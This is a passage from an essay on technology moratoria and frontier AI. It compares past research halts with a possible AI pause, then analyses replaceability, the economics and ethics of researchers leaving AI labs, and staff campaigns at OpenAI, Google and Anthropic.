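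The US government imposed a second pause in October 2014. That summer, its own laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu and discovered forgotten vials of smallpox. The government stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily. It set no end date, but planned to lift the pause once it had a new policy for reviewing such work. The pause lasted three years and two months, until December 2017. It initially stopped 21 projects, but the NIH exempted 10 of them before it ended.

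Both pauses ran long because they depended on governments agreeing on rules.

### Edited embryos

Any change to an embryo's DNA can pass to that person's descendants. In 2015, after the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made such changes much easier, scientists called for a halt to attempts to create babies from edited embryos. *Trust in Science* points out that the discussions followed the same course as in the 1970s, from informal talks to a published letter and then a conference.

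The December 2015 conference concluded that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. But nobody was responsible for deciding when either condition was met, and many laboratories already had the basic skills. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Several American scientists had known about his plans and hadn't made them public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

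No one else has credibly claimed to have done the same since, so his punishment and the outcry may have strengthened the halt. The halt now also faces commercial pressure. In 2025 an American startup called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to find out whether embryo editing could be made safe.

### Facial recognition for the police

In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies restricted facial recognition within four days:

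- IBM said it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. In 2023 it won a £54.7 million contract for a British government biometrics system that was to include face matching. IBM denied that this broke its promise.
- Amazon stopped police from using its facial recognition for a year, hoping that Congress would pass a law in the meantime. Congress didn't, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the halt indefinitely. In early 2024 a government list showed the FBI starting a project with the same software, which can also analyse images without identifying faces.
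- Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to American police until there was a national law based on human rights. There still isn't one. In 2024 it also barred American police from using its OpenAI service for facial recognition.

The halts mostly held, but the police still had facial recognition because other companies kept selling it. In 2023 the head of Clearview AI, a smaller competitor, said American police had run nearly a million searches with his product.

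The three companies also gave up very little. IBM was a minor supplier, and Microsoft said it hadn't been selling to American police departments. One of Amazon's early police customers, a sheriff's office in Oregon, was paying about $7 a month for its searches, according to a 2019 report in the *Washington Post*. All three companies were responding to the same protests, though the quick succession of their announcements suggests they were also following each other's example.

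### A halt before the technology exists

Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things nearly always use just one of the two. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to fight it, and viruses that normally kill bacteria might be unable to infect it. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. Several of them had wanted to create mirror organisms themselves, which makes their warning more credible.

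According to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), public funders supported mirror-life projects in the EU, the US and China, some as recently as 2019. No group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism now, and experts think building one would take another 10 to 30 years.

The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes how governments and international bodies have responded. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers recommended a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee wants a worldwide moratorium. In July the United States barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. There is no binding global ban, however, and many of the restrictions don't cover privately funded work.

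Scientists give up little by not making mirror bacteria, which don't seem to have many uses, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out. Mirror molecules are more useful. They last longer in the body than ordinary ones, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. Scientists therefore disagree about how close to a living mirror cell useful research should be allowed to get.

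Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that the United States should commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so. Such unilateral restraint seems easy to defend in this case. Making its own mirror bacteria would not protect a country from a rival's, so it is better off holding back whatever the rival does. AI developers see their situation differently because each tends to trust itself more than its rivals.

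### Testing a "resisted temptation"

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three cases in detail: nuclear power, trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines, and solar geoengineering.

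Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. It says climate scientists had a taboo against publishing on the subject until 2006, when the prominent atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke it. The number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 by 2009. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups still prevented outdoor experiments, so governments lacked the evidence they wanted before using the technology. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* therefore counts geoengineering among the long pauses that existing institutions have achieved.

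The temptation was much smaller than one would expect from the trillions. By AI Impacts' own estimate, a large country would gain a net $10 billion or so a year, and an oil company might gain almost nothing. A government could easily decide that this wasn't worth angering its neighbours. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concedes that uncertainty about who could collect the benefits is the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance.

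The pause was also less complete than AI Impacts thought. Its 2023 case study says that nobody was doing outdoor experiments with stratospheric particles, but a founder of the American startup Make Sunsets had released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022. He took no proper measurements, so the release may not count as an experiment, but he went ahead despite the taboo. The company now sells "cooling credits", though it took in only $10,328 in November 2026, according to Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026).

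Bigger investors have since arrived. Another startup, Stardust, has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers, according to Young's *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026). Stardust estimates that cooling the planet by about half a degree would cost roughly $10 billion a year. Último Segundo's *Empresa quer resfriar a Terra usando casca de ovo* (2026) reports that the geoengineering researcher David Keith complained that secret technology and a profit motive conflict with the openness this research needs. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a summit on intervening in the climate, which Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes as the field's coming-out party.

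Nobody has yet tried to cool the planet on a large scale, so the halt hasn't failed. But it held best when there was little private money to be made, and it is weakening now that investors can imagine someone paying for cooling. So I am wary of using it as evidence that a taboo can hold back a very profitable technology.

### The cases side by side

| Halt | Who had to stop | Money at stake | Who controlled funding | How visible a breach would be | End condition | Outcome |
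|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small network of laboratories | Large, but some years away | Mostly governments | Fairly visible once scientists published | An international conference | Held for 7 months, then rules replaced it |
| Bird flu experiments, 2012–13 | A few laboratories; 39 researchers signed | Little beyond grants | Mostly governments | Fairly visible once scientists published | 60 days | Held for 369 days |
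| US virus funding pause, 2014–17 | 21 projects at first | Little beyond grants | US government | Visible in funded work, less so elsewhere | A new federal policy | Lasted 3 years and 2 months, with 10 exemptions |
| Facial recognition for police, from 2020 | Three companies, while rivals carried on | Little for these three | The companies themselves | Partly visible in public contracts | One year for Amazon, a law for Microsoft, none for IBM | Mostly held, but police bought elsewhere |
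| Heritable genome editing, from 2015 | Many laboratories and clinics | Possibly large for fertility businesses | Governments and private investors | Hidden until someone talks | Safety and broad agreement, with no judge | Broken in 2018, no confirmed repeat by others |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | No known group is trying | Very little | Mostly governments so far | Unclear | None | Untested |
| Solar geoengineering | A few research groups and startups | Huge for the world, unclear for any one company | Governments, now also investors | Obvious at full scale, easy to miss with one balloon | None | Weakening |

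### Was there really little to lose?

The halts in virus research, mirror life and facial recognition succeeded largely because hardly anyone lost money, but that explanation fits recombinant DNA less well. In May 1974, two months before Berg's letter, the *New York Times* was already describing bacteria that might produce insulin. The Stanford patents earned about $255 million in licence fees before they expired in 1997, and companies that used them sold products worth billions.

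The profit from recombinant DNA was larger than people tend to remember, and some of the scientists foresaw it. But the moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments delayed that profit by only a few months. Everyone stopped the same experiments at the same time, and Stanford secured its claim by applying for a patent during the wait. Berg's laboratory fared much worse when it stopped alone in 1971, because others overtook it. People may accept a delay to a very large profit if they don't fall behind their competitors.

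Nuclear power is a better example of a long halt with a lot of money at stake. AI Impacts estimates that some countries forgo tens of billions of dollars a year by preventing or limiting new plants, and that safety rules have made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. These limits were legally binding, so a power company couldn't gain by ignoring them. Regulators also tend to be cautious because they are blamed if something they approve goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well. AI Impacts thinks they were too cautious about nuclear power, so a system that can stop dangerous technologies may also stop useful ones.

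AI developers have more to lose than the biologists did. A six-week delay could cost Anthropic an estimated $2.8 billion a quarter at the upper end, about eleven times what the Stanford patents earned over their lifetime, without adjusting for inflation.

### How AI developers compare

The halts that lasted usually involved few people. Frontier AI is similar in that only a handful of companies train the models, though these companies are in more than one country and some distrust each other.

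The biologists mostly depended on public grants, so a funder could enforce a halt without a new law. No funder has that power over the frontier AI developers. A private company may still follow rules that don't bind it when it relies on people who are bound by them, as Genentech did, but the large AI companies have their own researchers and rely much less on publicly funded laboratories.

Biologists had to publish their results to get credit, so anyone who broke a halt would usually have had to reveal the breach to benefit from it. He Jiankui, for example, announced his own breach. But an AI developer can benefit from a secret model by using it in its own research.

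Stopping was also easier because the pauses covered only a narrow kind of work. Mertz's colleagues could carry on with frog DNA, and chemists can still make mirror molecules. AI developers have tried to draw similar lines, for instance by keeping a new model out of capability research while safety work continues. But the same model and chips can be used for both kinds of research, and AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

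AI developers decide for themselves when a pause should end, while the American virus researchers had to wait for their government. Leaving that decision to an outsider is also risky, because the outsider may never act. Microsoft has been waiting for a law since 2020. It can afford to wait, but a frontier developer with large computing bills might give up waiting.

In 1974, the condition that mattered most seems to have been that nobody fell behind by stopping. AI developers are further from meeting that condition than any of the others. A company that pauses while its rivals train has no patent to protect its position, and no pause so far has covered all the leading companies at once.

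Even a halt as successful as these might not be enough for AI. Most of the danger from nuclear power grows with the number of plants, so a rule that most countries follow still removes much of the risk. The halt on embryo editing survived one scientist breaking it because the direct harm was limited to a few children and their families. AI Impacts warns, however, that a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone.

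## What changes when one person leaves a well-paid job

After Janet Mertz dropped her cloning experiment, two other scientists cloned genes using her method. If someone quits a frontier developer over safety, the work may also go on without them. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not. It matters a great deal to the ethics of quitting, and it depends partly on economics.

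### How many jobs one departure removes

Suppose *N* people do AI research and one of them leaves the field for good. Employers now have a vacancy, so they raise pay by some small fraction *x*. At the higher pay, some employers give up on filling a post, and some people switch from other work. An elasticity measures the size of each response:

- The elasticity of demand, *d*, is the percentage by which employers cut jobs when pay rises by 1%. Here they cut *dxN* jobs.
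- The elasticity of supply, *s*, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows when pay rises by 1%. Here *sxN* newcomers arrive.

Pay stops rising once the jobs cut and the newcomers add up to the one vacancy, so *dxN* + *sxN* = 1. Then *xN* = 1/(*d* + *s*), and the number of jobs lost is *dxN* = *d*/(*d* + *s*).

If *d* is 0.5 and *s* is 1, employment falls by 0.5/1.5, or a third of a job. Scarce specialists take years to train, so higher pay attracts few new ones at first. If this makes *s* only 0.2, employment falls by 0.5/0.7, or about 0.7 of a job.

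*What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, applies the same reasoning to someone who joins an industry and explains how one person can have a fractional effect. Suppose a newcomer lowers the going wage from $15.01 to $15.00 an hour. Usually nobody responds to a one-cent change, but if there is a 50% chance that it leads to one more hire, the newcomer adds half a job on average.

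The elasticities above are only illustrations. 80,000 Hours found few estimates for particular industries, and its own guesses vary widely. One person's choice barely changes the total number of workers in a profession where the state limits training places, as it does for British doctors. It may change the total by nearly one in a very specialised job that an employer struggles to fill.

Some companies hire everyone they can find who is good enough, so a person who leaves was not keeping anybody else out. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, gives this as a reason to expect the higher figure at those companies. A commenter replied that the standard for "good enough" probably falls when people leave the field, which lets others in. Another commenter, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, put the usual effect at 0.2 to 0.8 of a job.

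Scarcity alone doesn't guarantee a large effect. A lab that will pay almost anything to fill a post has a low *d* as well as a low *s*. If *d* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.2, one departure removes only a third of a job, because the lab outbids another employer for a replacement. That employer then has a vacancy. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the iteration effect. A departure sets off a chain of replacements, and its consequences depend on every step, so the final loss might fall on a university or a safety group.

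The formula also applies to the whole field. Someone who moves from one frontier developer to another removes no jobs from it at all.

### Skill, colleagues and the next job

Counting only the jobs lost understates the effect of a departure if the replacement is less productive. Suppose a replacement would be 70% as productive as the person who left. When a third of a job disappears, the two-thirds that is refilled produces only 0.47 of the leaver's output, so the field loses 0.53 of that output instead of 0.33. In the example with scarce specialists, the loss rises from about 0.7 to 0.8.

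That is still a small part of a large company. If a lab had 1,000 equally good researchers and its progress were proportional to their number, losing 0.7 of a researcher for a year would set it back by about six hours. Losing a researcher who contributes as much as 50 ordinary ones could set it back by more than two weeks if the lab found no substitute. So the effect of leaving depends far more on who leaves than on the exact elasticities.

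AI complicates both estimates. Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, and its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A lab loses less when someone leaves if AI can take over their tasks, but people who can direct the AI well matter more than before if the lab is short of them.

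Departures can also change how much internal opposition a risky release meets. Suppose 30 people on a team of 100 would object to the release. If 10 of them leave and only two of their replacements share their concerns, 22 objectors remain. The company has lost more than a quarter of its internal opposition but very little research capacity. A resignation may also increase opposition, if losing a respected colleague persuades others to take the danger seriously.

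A person's next job can matter more than the vacancy they leave. A capability researcher who moves into safety research takes effort away from capabilities and adds it to safety. Someone who starts a new lab, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI, may intensify the race. Extra labs have that effect in Gan's model.

### What staff would give up

Leaving can mean giving up a lot of money. OpenAI's British company employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, mostly in salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee across OpenAI's workforce of roughly 4,000, according to the *Wall Street Journal* analysis in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. That was 34 times the average at 18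 large technology companies in the year before they went public.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic staff and others held options worth $98.2 billion on paper on 30 June 2026. An option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price, which averaged $2.89 for these options. The shares closed at $106.45 on 30 November. Holders could already exercise about half of the options by value, and the rest still had conditions attached.

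Anthropic also awards shares directly. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that employees earn most of these awards over four years. Anthropic had yet to record $23.7 billion of the cost of these awards, or about $4.5 million for each of the 5,300 people it employed in September. The company hasn't published who holds what, so the average is a poor guide to any one person's awards, but it gives some idea of what staff forfeit if they leave before earning theirs.

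OpenAI told staff it would end a rule that made new employees wait six months before they started to earn their shares, so someone who has doubts soon after joining could leave with some shares.

Shares that staff have already earned make it easier to leave. Anthropic arranged a $4.66 billion share sale in April 2026, open to current and former employees, and *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) puts sales by staff at OpenAI and Anthropic at $14 billion. An early employee with millions in the bank can resign on principle much more easily than a recent recruit with a mortgage and three years of share awards still to earn.

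People who leave still have a financial interest in the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes a timetable restricting sales by current and former staff well into 2027. Some eligible holders could sell up to 10% of their covered shares on the first trading day and a further 35% after the company's 2026 results. A former employee who warns the public about Anthropic may therefore reduce the value of shares they can't yet sell.

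The best evidence that top researchers are scarce is how much companies have paid for them. In summer 2025, Meta offered senior researchers at rival labs packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases up to $1 billion. More than 20 people left OpenAI for Meta, and OpenAI gave some research and engineering staff one-off bonuses, a few worth millions. High pay could also result from a sudden rise in demand, so it doesn't prove that supply is inelastic. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees to 5,300 in 21 months, so it can evidently find plenty of good people for most jobs.

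### The price of work that people think is wrong

Some people would rather not do work they consider immoral, no matter how well someone else would do it. For *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) asked 177 students in Switzerland to rate how immoral 20 industries were, and compared the ratings with workers' wages. Wages were 14.8% higher for each standard deviation of perceived immorality, after adjusting for differences such as workers' age and experience. With another set of industries, the premium was 7.4% using students' ratings and 9.1% using ratings from a broader sample of the public.

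Those industries could differ in other ways that affect pay, so Schneider and colleagues also built small labour markets in a laboratory. In one experiment, 240 participants named the wage they would accept for advising a client. The advice was honest in some markets, while in others it was a lie that could cost the client money and take malaria treatment away from a child. The honest job paid around 3 Swiss francs per round, and the dishonest one paid about 2.6 francs more. People who had refused to lie for money in an earlier game applied for the dishonest job in 62% of rounds, compared with 91% for those who had lied.

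The second experiment, with 354 participants, is closer to the dilemma of an AI researcher. The objectionable job was to spread a false statement about gun violence and move donations from a gun safety group to the National Rifle Association. If nobody wanted one of the four jobs, a computer did it, so refusing a job did not prevent it from being done. Participants who accepted a job could also spend 0.2 francs to make the transfer smaller, which the computer never did.

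The more honest group applied for the objectionable job in 79% of rounds, compared with 97% for the less honest group, although someone who cared only about results should have taken the job and limited the damage. In the last five rounds the job paid 0.95 francs, nearly twice what it would have paid if nobody had minded doing it.

The honest participants' reluctance had a downside. Across the objectionable job and a similar one that did good, workers from the honest group chose the more generous option 40% of the time, compared with 16% for other workers. To the researchers' surprise, workers chose that option more often in the objectionable job than in the good one, perhaps partly because the objectionable job paid better. Still, an employer that drives away its most scrupulous workers may well get replacements who do less to limit harm.

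If AI research came to seem less moral, companies would probably have to pay researchers more. OpenAI's share-based pay of $1.5 million per person for 4,000 people comes to $6 billion a year. Applying the Swiss premiums would add between $440 million and $890 million. The comparison is rough because the pay figure dates from 2025 and nobody has shown that Swiss wages are a good guide to AI researchers' pay. Even the higher amount is less than 2% of the $50 billion a year that OpenAI was earning in late 2026.

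Departures can raise the wage bill even if the industry's reputation doesn't change. In the formula above, pay rises by *x* for all *N* workers, which costs employers *xN* = 1/(*d* + *s*) extra salaries. They save *d*/(*d* + *s*) of a salary on the jobs that disappear. With *d* at 0.5 and *s* at 0.2, they pay 1.43 extra salaries and save 0.71, so one departure costs them about 0.7 of a salary. With *d* at 0.1, the net cost is three salaries. When employers insist on filling jobs, a departure removes fewer of them but costs the employers more. Real companies can limit this cost by giving raises only to the people they most fear losing, as OpenAI seems to have done with its bonuses.

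### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they can tell themselves that someone else will act if they refuse. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered people €10 to let a healthy laboratory mouse be killed. When people decided alone, 45.9% took the money. When several buyers and sellers could trade over a mouse's life, 75.9% of sellers were willing to let it die for €10 or less. A seller who refused could reason that another would make the deal. But the traders decided repeatedly, while the people deciding alone did so only once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir later found that the gap disappeared when people repeated both kinds of decision.

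Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested the excuse more directly. They put people in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if at least one member chose the money. Significantly more people chose the money in these groups than when each person decided whether a single mouse died.

Suppose each of the other seven takes the money with a probability of 45.9%, as in the 2013 study. The chance that all seven refuse is 0.541 to the power of seven, or about 1.4%. One person's refusal therefore saves eight mice 1.4% of the time, or about a tenth of a mouse on average. The participants had reason to think their own choice made little difference, but if all eight reason this way, the mice are very unlikely to be saved.

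People may be less able to excuse an act by saying that someone else would do it anyway when they agree that the act is wrong. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran experiments in which a competitor might take a profitable but unethical deal if a participant turned it down. A 2017 version of the paper reported that people didn't use the excuse when a social norm treated the selfish act as immoral, and were more inclined to be selfish when no such norm existed. The published version says more cautiously that the data are consistent with a norm limiting the excuse. AI researchers have no settled norm about working at a frontier developer, so the excuse is probably easy for them to use.

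### Whether being replaceable excuses anyone

The excuse that one person's choice makes no difference may be tempting, but it can still be a good argument. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), where he warned against ignoring effects that are too small to notice. In his example, 100 bandits each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. Later, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 villagers. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers still go hungry.

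In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, MacAskill (2014) uses replaceability to defend taking a lucrative job, even a morally controversial one, to give the money away. If someone else would have done the job, the worker adds little to its harm. But the other candidate would probably have kept the pay, so nearly all the donations are extra. MacAskill accepts that his argument leans towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, but argues that every moral theory should give some weight to making a difference.

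80,000 Hours, which MacAskill and Todd founded, later retreated from the simplest form of this argument. In his comment on Kuhn's post, Todd insisted that the group had never called a worker's net effect zero. But in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours admitted that it had sometimes suggested the direct effect was typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. It apologised for the confusion and pointed out that if replaceability halves a person's effect, half of a large harm is still large.

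The same post raises the matter of complicity. It is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to kill them anyway. On this view, a researcher who believes a project is seriously wrong shouldn't work on it merely because others are willing to. The comparison is weaker for someone who is unsure whether the project is wrong, as many AI researchers are.

Bernard Williams made a different objection in 1973. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who strongly opposes chemical and biological weapons. George is offered a job researching them, and if he refuses, it will go to someone who would pursue the work more enthusiastically. Someone who counts only results will tell George to accept. Williams objected that, by this reasoning, George must set aside the convictions that make his life his own whenever other people's plans make that useful. His argument is about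 integrity and doesn't depend on George's refusal slowing the research.

A consequentialist may also have reason to quit, because a small chance of a large effect can be worth a lot. Suppose a lab would postpone a training run by six weeks if at least 20 of its 100 most important researchers quit. One of these researchers thinks that every number of other departures from 0 to 99 is equally likely. There is then a 1% chance that exactly 19 others leave and her resignation causes the postponement, so on average she gains about ten hours of delay by quitting. If she is sure that no more than five others would leave, she gains nothing this way, so the value of quitting depends heavily on what her colleagues are likely to do.

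### Leaving or arguing from inside

Investors face a similar choice when they own shares in a harmful company. They can sell their shares (exit) or keep them and vote to change the company (voice). *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two in a model where companies cause externalities and some people care about them. In the model, voice leads to the best outcome for society if a majority of investors are even slightly socially responsible, while exit does so only if everyone is significantly responsible.

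Suppose delaying a model would cost a company's shareholders $2.8 billion and benefit everyone else by $10 billion. An investor who owns a millionth of the company would lose $2,800. If she cares about other people's gains and losses one hundred-thousandth as much as her own, their net gain of about $7.2 billion is worth $72,000 to her. If her vote decides the matter, she will vote for the delay. If she sells her shares instead, a buyer who doesn't care about the harm can take her place, much as another researcher can replace one who quits. Her sale lowers the share price slightly, but she can't bring about the delay alone.

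The result depends on most of the votes belonging to people who care at least a little, and on the company doing what they vote for. If most investors are purely selfish, voice fails and exit works better, though neither generally gives the best outcome.

Employees of AI companies mostly don't have that kind of vote. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly sets aside $50 billion for employee stock program* reports that OpenAI's staff own about 26% of the company, but shares don't necessarily bring control. At Anthropic, any four of the seven founders can decide an ordinary question, so an employee there needs to persuade four people who already say they take the danger seriously. That might be easier than persuading thousands of shareholders. But if those four disagree, the employee can't outvote them, and threatening to leave may be the only pressure available.

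### The case for staying and the case for leaving

People who stay for the sake of safety usually believe that someone will build very powerful AI whether they help or not, and they would rather it were built by people who worry about it. Only insiders can study the newest models before release, see a bad test result while there is still time to act, and tell an executive in private that a safeguard isn't ready. If they resign, someone less worried may replace them. Those who stay can also give away much of what they earn, and Anthropic's founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares. The laboratory evidence that scrupulous workers did more to limit harm supports this case, although only a few cents were at stake in that experiment.

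People who favour leaving answer that the AI race depends on skilled researchers, and that the best of them are the hardest to replace and bring the danger closer, whatever they intend. Their presence also reassures recruits, customers and politicians that the company is responsible. Staying may change them too, because it is hard to judge a project fairly when millions of dollars in unvested shares depend on it. Karnofsky described strong pressure at Anthropic to find that its models hadn't crossed certain thresholds, even though he was arguing in his employer's favour. A person who has left can speak more freely and doesn't have to defend the company's next compromise.

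The case for leaving is strongest for a leading capability researcher who thinks the race is too dangerous, because their ordinary work speeds it up and they are hard to replace. A safety researcher who has recently stopped or changed a risky decision has a good reason to stay. That reason is weaker for one who can't name any such decision, particularly if the company cites their work when asked whether it is being careful.

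## What resignations and staff campaigns have achieved

A company can usually replace one researcher but not nearly all of them at once. On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, hundreds of employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 staff eventually signed. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

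No other staff campaign at a frontier developer has won so much so quickly. The staff also had a lot of money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for investors to buy their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation that spring. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. Microsoft had also offered jobs to anyone who left, reportedly at matching pay, so threatening to resign was less risky than it looks.

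The staff's demand for Altman's return also protected their shares, so the episode doesn't show that staff can make a company give up money, though many of them probably wanted him back for other reasons too. He might have returned anyway, because investors wanted him back and the board had begun talking to him over the weekend, before the staff's letter appeared. The letter wasn't a vote against safety either, since a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that the board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about the safety of the company's products.

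### Google's drone contract

In March 2018 journalists reported that Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage, under a programme called Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees had signed a protest letter by early April, and the total eventually passed 4,000, about 5% of the workforce. About a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Six days later it published a set of AI principles, including a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

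Google agreed to leave Maven after about three months of protest. It probably wouldn't have left otherwise, since leaked emails showed that managers hoped the work would grow. But leaving cost Google little. The contract was worth at least $15 million, and the emails mentioned a possible $250 million a year. Even the larger amount was about 0.2% of the 2018 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and in 2024 it gave Palantir a $480 million contract for the programme's software.

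The weapons pledge lasted six years and eight months. Google removed it in February 2025, and two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. By then Google had become tougher on staff protests. In April 2024 it fired about 50 employees, by the protesters' count, after sit-ins against a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon have with the Israeli government. Google kept that contract. The larger sum may explain the different outcome, and so may a weaker job market for software engineers, which made staff easier to replace.

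### A contract clause and a share of the chips

OpenAI faced two complaints from departing employees in May 2024, one about something cheap and the other about something expensive.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, resigned in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly. OpenAI asked people who left to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Vox published the terms on 17 May. Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed by them. Within a week OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not take their shares or hold them to the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

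Jan Leike had co-led the team that reportedly never got the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it. He resigned the week Vox published the terms, and wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". On 28 May, OpenAI set up a safety committee of its board, with Altman as a member. Leike took his work to Anthropic, a rival, the same day.

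In the same month, with journalists watching closely, OpenAI's managers dropped the clause but did not give up the chips, which they needed to compete. They lost almost nothing by dropping the clause, since OpenAI said it had never used it to take anyone's shares. That difference is the obvious explanation, though the clause was also much harder to defend in public, and perhaps in court, than keeping the chips.

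Other insiders then asked for more freedom to speak about risks. The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an open letter in June 2024, six of them anonymously. They argued that without effective government oversight, staff are among the few people who can hold these companies to account. Engadget lists four demands: no retaliation, an anonymous way to warn regulators and the public, a culture of open criticism, and no agreements that stop people from speaking about risks. In September 2025, California passed a law that protects some AI company staff who report catastrophic dangers. The signatories probably helped, but lawmakers had already put similar protections into an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

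### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest staff letter about slowing down, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and rules needed to pace automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

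*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), an unofficial copy of the list, shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and Leike signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi) quotes an estimate that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed by that evening.

These are much smaller shares than at OpenAI in 2023, and the signatories weren't opposing their employers, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had already discussed the need for pacing with the White House. One of thezvi's readers commented that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, as in 2023, and doubted that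 this one would move Washington. The reader seems right about where staff power comes from, because the government doesn't depend on these people coming to work.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the danger of AI that people can't control, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Thezvi preferred Soares's version but thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. So we can't infer from the number of signatures how many staff would support a demand that required their employer to give something up.

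The letter may still have helped the companies learn about each other. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. In a stag hunt, where each company would slow down if it expected the others to, hundreds of signatures from a rival's staff might make a company more willing to slow down. But the signatures shouldn't count for very much, because people give up little by signing. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

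### What Jacob Coxon gave up

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher at Anthropic, was also a signatory. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he resigned in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years in total at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote of them, "Neither company is acting responsibly." *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry.

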